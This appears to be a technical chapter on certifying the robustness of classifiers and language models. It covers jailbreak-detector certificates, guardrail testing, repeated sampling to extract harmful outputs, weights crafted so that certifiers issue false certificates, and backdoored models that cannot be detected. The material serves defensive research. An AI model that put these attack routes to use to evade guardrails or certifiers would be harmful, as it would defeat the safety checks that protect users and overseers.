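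*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound of this kind for ordinary errors. The guardrail is a language model instructed to block malicious requests and let the rest through. If 1% of requests are malicious, a guardrail that lets everything through has an error rate of only 1%, so the paper bounds the error rate among malicious requests alone. It tests several candidate instructions, applies an exact binomial bound to each with a correction for the number of candidates, and keeps the one that passes the most harmless requests. If a candidate misses none of the test attacks, certifying with 95% confidence that it misses at most 5% of attacks takes 59 test attacks when it is the only candidate and 104 when it is one of ten.

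In a second version, a language model rewrites the instructions after seeing earlier results, which would normally invalidate the test set. Jawad and colleagues avoid this by releasing only limited information about the test set to the search. Both guarantees assume that future attacks resemble a random sample from the same distribution as the test attacks. People who invent new attacks to get past the guardrail break that assumption.

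### The data changes

Let ν be the distribution of future inputs. The total variation distance τ between μ and ν is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set. Applying this to V_r gives

ν(V_r) ≤ μ(V_r) + τ.

If instead ν has a density relative to μ that is at most κ everywhere, then

ν(V_r) ≤ κ · μ(V_r).

For example, suppose a class grows from 1% of inputs to 5%, and the distribution within each class stays the same. Then τ is 4% and κ is 5. If the vulnerable mass was at most 1%, both inequalities give a new bound of 5%, and the true value reaches 5% if the vulnerable inputs are exactly that class. If the vulnerable mass was at most 0.1%, the bound from κ is 0.5%, much tighter than the 4.1% from τ.

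Neither inequality helps if the data moves to a set that had probability zero under μ. For example, if μ is standard normal and the classifier's threshold is at 0, the decision boundary has probability zero. If a broken sensor then starts to report exactly 0 every time, every input lies on the boundary and is vulnerable at every positive radius.

A third inequality covers changes that move each input only a little, such as a slight change in lighting. If every new input is within s of the old input that it replaces, then in R^d

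ν(V_r) ≤ μ(V_(r+s)).

Suppose y replaces x, with ‖y − x‖ ≤ s, and some input y′ within r of y has a different class from y. The class of x cannot equal both f(y) and f(y′), so x has an input of another class within r + s. For standard normal data with a threshold at 0, moving every input by up to 0.1 therefore raises the bound on the share of inputs within r = 0.1 of another class from 8.0% to 15.9%. The bound holds even if all the new data lies in a set to which μ gave probability zero.

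For images, τ and κ are usually unknown, because estimating them means comparing two distributions in thousands of dimensions. It is easier to test again on the new data, and the same certifier works there because pointwise certificates do not depend on μ. If it certifies all of 299 inputs drawn at random from ν, the vulnerable mass under ν is at most 1% with 95% confidence. An operator can also track the share of incoming inputs that fail certification, which will usually rise when the data drifts towards the boundary.

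### The attacker makes a different kind of change

A certificate in one norm can be nearly useless against a change that people hardly notice. For example, a handwritten 1 might be a white stroke 20 pixels tall and 2 pixels wide on a black background. Moving it one pixel to the side turns 20 pixels black and another 20 white. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this change has Euclidean length √40, or about 6.3. Turning a 5-by-5 patch from black to white is a change of length 5. The best recent results for Lipschitz networks certify radii of at most 1.

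A larger radius would not solve the problem. Adding a horizontal bar of 10 by 2 pixels to the top of the stroke turns the 1 into a 7, a change of length only 4.5. A classifier robust at radius 6.3 would have to give the two digits the same label.

We can instead define the vulnerable set using the changes we care about. Let N(x) be the set of permitted versions of x, for example all shifts by up to two pixels in each direction, and call x vulnerable if the model gives some version in N(x) a different class. The sampling argument for population certificates still applies. There are only 25 such shifts, so we can run the model on all of them. Rotations are harder because there are infinitely many angles, so the certifier has to bound how much the scores can change between the angles it tests. In either case the certificate covers only the permitted changes, so it doesn't cover an attacker who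 shifts the image and also adds a patch.

### Certificates for language models

Text certificates usually limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the attacker may replace. One common method hides most of the tokens at random, has the model classify what is left, and takes a majority vote over many random choices. If the text has n tokens and each vote uses s of them, an attacker who replaces d tokens cannot affect the votes in which all d are hidden. The share of these votes is

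(n − d choose s) / (n choose s).

With n = 20 and s = 2, replacing five tokens can change at most 44.7% of the votes. If 95% of the votes originally agreed, at least 95% − 44.7% = 50.3% still do, so the majority is unchanged. The guarantee fails if six tokens are replaced.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) smooths detectors of harmful requests in a similar way, by replacing tokens at random. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, its certificate for a detector based on GPT-4o covers an average of 2.02 replaced tokens. If the attacker can change only a designated region at the end of the request, the average for a detector based on Llama-3-8B is 6.41. Rewording a sentence usually changes more tokens than either average. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) also restricts the attacker,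 who can change the user's query but not the developer's instructions or the chat template.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested existing text certificates on such models in *CertMoE*. On a sentiment dataset, standard attacks succeeded inside the region certified as safe for more than 30% of the certificates. They attribute this to the router, since a small change to the text can activate different experts. Their method first certifies that the chosen experts stay within a larger pool, then certifies the model restricted to that pool. In some cases the attacks could break none of the resulting certificates, but the method about doubled the running time.

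However, the voting argument holds regardless of how the model computes its answers, even for a mixture of experts, so routing alone cannot explain these failures. If an attack breaks 30% of the certificates, it may have targeted the underlying model, which a smoothing certificate does not cover, or the certifier may have estimated the votes badly.

Longer conversations weaken the guarantees further. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a worst-case probability p that the conversation stays safe for one more turn. The bound for k turns is p^k, so p = 0.95 gives 0.60 after ten turns and 0.36 after twenty. The paper proposes replacing p with β, the worst-case probability that the conversation stays safe and also keeps most of its distance from the unsafe region. It presents this as an improvement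 when β exceeds p, which is impossible under its definitions because staying safe at a distance is a special case of staying safe. The formal guarantee covers only small edits to each message, such as a few changed characters, and not attacks that gradually steer a conversation towards a harmful subject.

Language models carry another risk because the same prompt can produce different responses. If 0.1% of the responses to a prompt are harmful, an attacker who submits it 5,000 times gets a harmful response with probability 99.3%, as in the calculation for images. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) bound the probability that a single response to a fixed prompt is harmful. If 1,000 sampled responses are all harmless, the usual 99% confidence interval for this probability runs from 0 to 0.53%, so it cannot show that harmful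 responses are possible. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues instead search for harmful responses and add up the exact probabilities that the model assigns to them. The total is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful response, even if the search misses most of them.

A lower bound can prove only that a model is unsafe. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes both lower and upper bounds by exploring the most likely responses first. If the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 90% and the unacceptable ones 2%, the chance of an unacceptable response is between 2% and 10%. Checking more responses narrows this range. *BEAVER* also samples prompts that wrap a request in adversarial instructions, and calls a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable response is below a chosen threshold. For every task and each of five models, at least 42%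 of this distribution of prompts was risky, with 95% confidence. In a simpler version of the same idea, *Lumos* (2025) samples prompts from a stated distribution, counts the safe responses, and computes a binomial interval.

These are population certificates for prompts, so they don't protect against an attacker who chooses prompts outside the distribution. An attacker may also tamper with the training data, and protection against that requires a separate kind of certificate. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) provides such certificates for generated text, including the calls that AI agents make to software tools.

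### Random tests can miss nearby attacks

Adding random noise to inputs is a tempting way to check robustness, but in high dimensions it can miss a boundary very close to the data. Let x be at distance ε from a flat boundary, and choose a random point from the ball of radius δ > ε around x. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove that this point lies beyond the boundary with probability at most

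½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

in n dimensions.

*Proof.* The part of the ball beyond the boundary is a cap. Let z be the point of the boundary nearest to x. A point of the cap is at distance t ≥ ε from x in the direction of z and at some distance u sideways, with t² + u² ≤ δ². Its squared distance from z is

(t − ε)² + u² ≤ δ² − 2tε + ε² ≤ δ² − ε².

The cap therefore fits inside half of a ball of radius √(δ² − ε²), and dividing the volume of this half-ball by that of the original ball gives the bound. ∎

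A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 dimensions. At that size, random noise of up to five times the length of the shortest attack crosses a flat boundary with probability at most 3 × 10^(−28), so no feasible number of random tests would find a crossing. In five dimensions, the same noise would cross with probability 32%.

Sutton and colleagues compared the effects of adversarial attacks and random noise on trained networks. For each image on which a gradient-based attack could fool the network, they tried 2,000 random perturbations at each of several sizes, measured as multiples of the smallest successful attack. The next table gives results for test images. In the first three rows, each network separates two classes, and the numbers are medians over pairs of classes. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images.

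| Dataset | Fooled by the attack | Of these, fooled by noise up to 2× as long | 5× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

Noise twice as long as a successful attack almost never fooled the classifier, even with 2,000 tries. But the flat-boundary model underestimates how often longer noise succeeds. For CIFAR-10, it predicts that 2,000 tries with noise ten times as long as the attack would fool the classifier on at most 0.02% of the images, while the measured share was 40.6%. Either the real boundaries are far from flat at that scale, or the attack often missed a shorter perturbation that would have succeeded.

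Sutton and colleagues argue that certification by random noise is also exponentially inefficient. That follows if the total length of the noise stays fixed as the dimension n grows, but randomized smoothing fixes the standard deviation σ of the noise in each coordinate, so the total length grows like √n. With σ = 0.5 and n = 3,072, the length is about 28. At this σ, the noise moves an image at distance 1.16 from a flat boundary across it with probability 1%, which is easy to measure and doesn't depend on the dimension.

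Random changes are still worth guarding against in their own right. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, studied harmless changes to prompts, such as typing errors and different formatting. Unlike small noise on images, these often reduced accuracy substantially. They attribute the difference to the low dimension of the model's internal features, which for each task vary mainly along four or five directions. Their method subtracts the average shift that random changes cause in the model's scores. Averaged over tasks, this raised the performance they can certify on new, randomly altered prompts from 0.4–19% to 5–43%, depending on the model and the type of change. These certificates do not cover a person who looks for the worst wording.

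### What probabilistic robustness promises

Probabilistic robustness, a compromise between random tests and full robustness, allows a classifier to fail on up to a fraction p of the perturbations drawn from a chosen distribution around an input. Robey and colleagues proposed training for this property in 2022 because requiring robustness to every perturbation often reduces accuracy.

The promise can be much weaker than it sounds. Suppose the perturbations are uniform in a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, and p = 1%. With a flat boundary, an input fails the requirement only if it is within about 0.042 of the boundary. If every input is between 0.042 and 0.05 from the boundary, the classifier meets the requirement at all of them, but an attacker with r = 0.05 can change every prediction.

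*It Begins with a Boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further problem with the original training objective, which depends only on whether most perturbations of an input get the correct label, not on the prediction at the input itself. A classifier can therefore misclassify a training example without penalty by enclosing it in a very thin spike of the wrong class. The paper's corrected objective is the ordinary error plus the probability that an input is correctly classified but has more than a fraction p of its perturbations in another class. This second term is a probabilistic version of the nonlocal perimeter from adversarial training.

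They also study a smoother penalty, which rises in proportion to the fraction of perturbations that change the class and reaches its maximum when that fraction is p. As p tends to 0, the lowest achievable value of the repaired objective with this penalty tends to that of adversarial training. In high dimensions, p may have to be extremely small before the two values are close. In the example above, the penalty for an input at distance 0.2 from a flat boundary is far from its maximum unless p is around 10^(−28) or less.

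### Computers round their numbers

Most certificates assume exact real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) illustrates this with 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which in double precision can give 0 when computed from left to right but gives 1 when the subtraction is done first. The order of operations depends on the software and hardware, so the same network can give slightly different scores on different machines. *TAO* (2025) lists several causes of these differences, including how a graphics processor schedules its work.

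*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that rounding can make a certificate false even when a formally verified program issues it. For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, the counterexamples had radii of about two millionths or less, and a search at the usual radii found none. But Murray also found that a malicious supplier who controls the weights can magnify rounding errors while leaving accuracy almost unchanged, so that the certifier issues false certificates for ordinary test images at the usual radii.

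A larger Lipschitz constant cannot repair this, because rounding can change a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's method instead computes a bound E on the effect of rounding throughout the ball around the input, and requires

margin > L·r + E,

where L is now a Lipschitz constant for the margin itself. If L = 2 and r = 0.3, a margin of 0.61 passes the usual test, but it fails if E = 0.02. The certifier must also round its own calculations in the safe direction. On all but one of the models in Murray's tests, this added protection cost few certificates, and each check took milliseconds. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, although the program that issues the certificates is separate and unverified.

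Rounding also makes existence results less useful. The compact-core argument guarantees some positive radius, but that radius may be smaller than the gap between neighbouring numbers the computer can represent.

### An untrusted trainer

Lange and Vasilyan cite a 2022 result on backdoors by Goldwasser and colleagues, who proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish some backdoored models from honestly trained ones.

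Sound pointwise certificates remain valid for a model with an undetectable backdoor. If the backdoor affects nearly every input, the certifier will certify almost none of them. But an efficient certifier must then fail to certify nearly as many inputs for the honestly trained model, or its failure rate could be used to detect the backdoor. A user who sees few certificates therefore cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor or is merely hard to certify.
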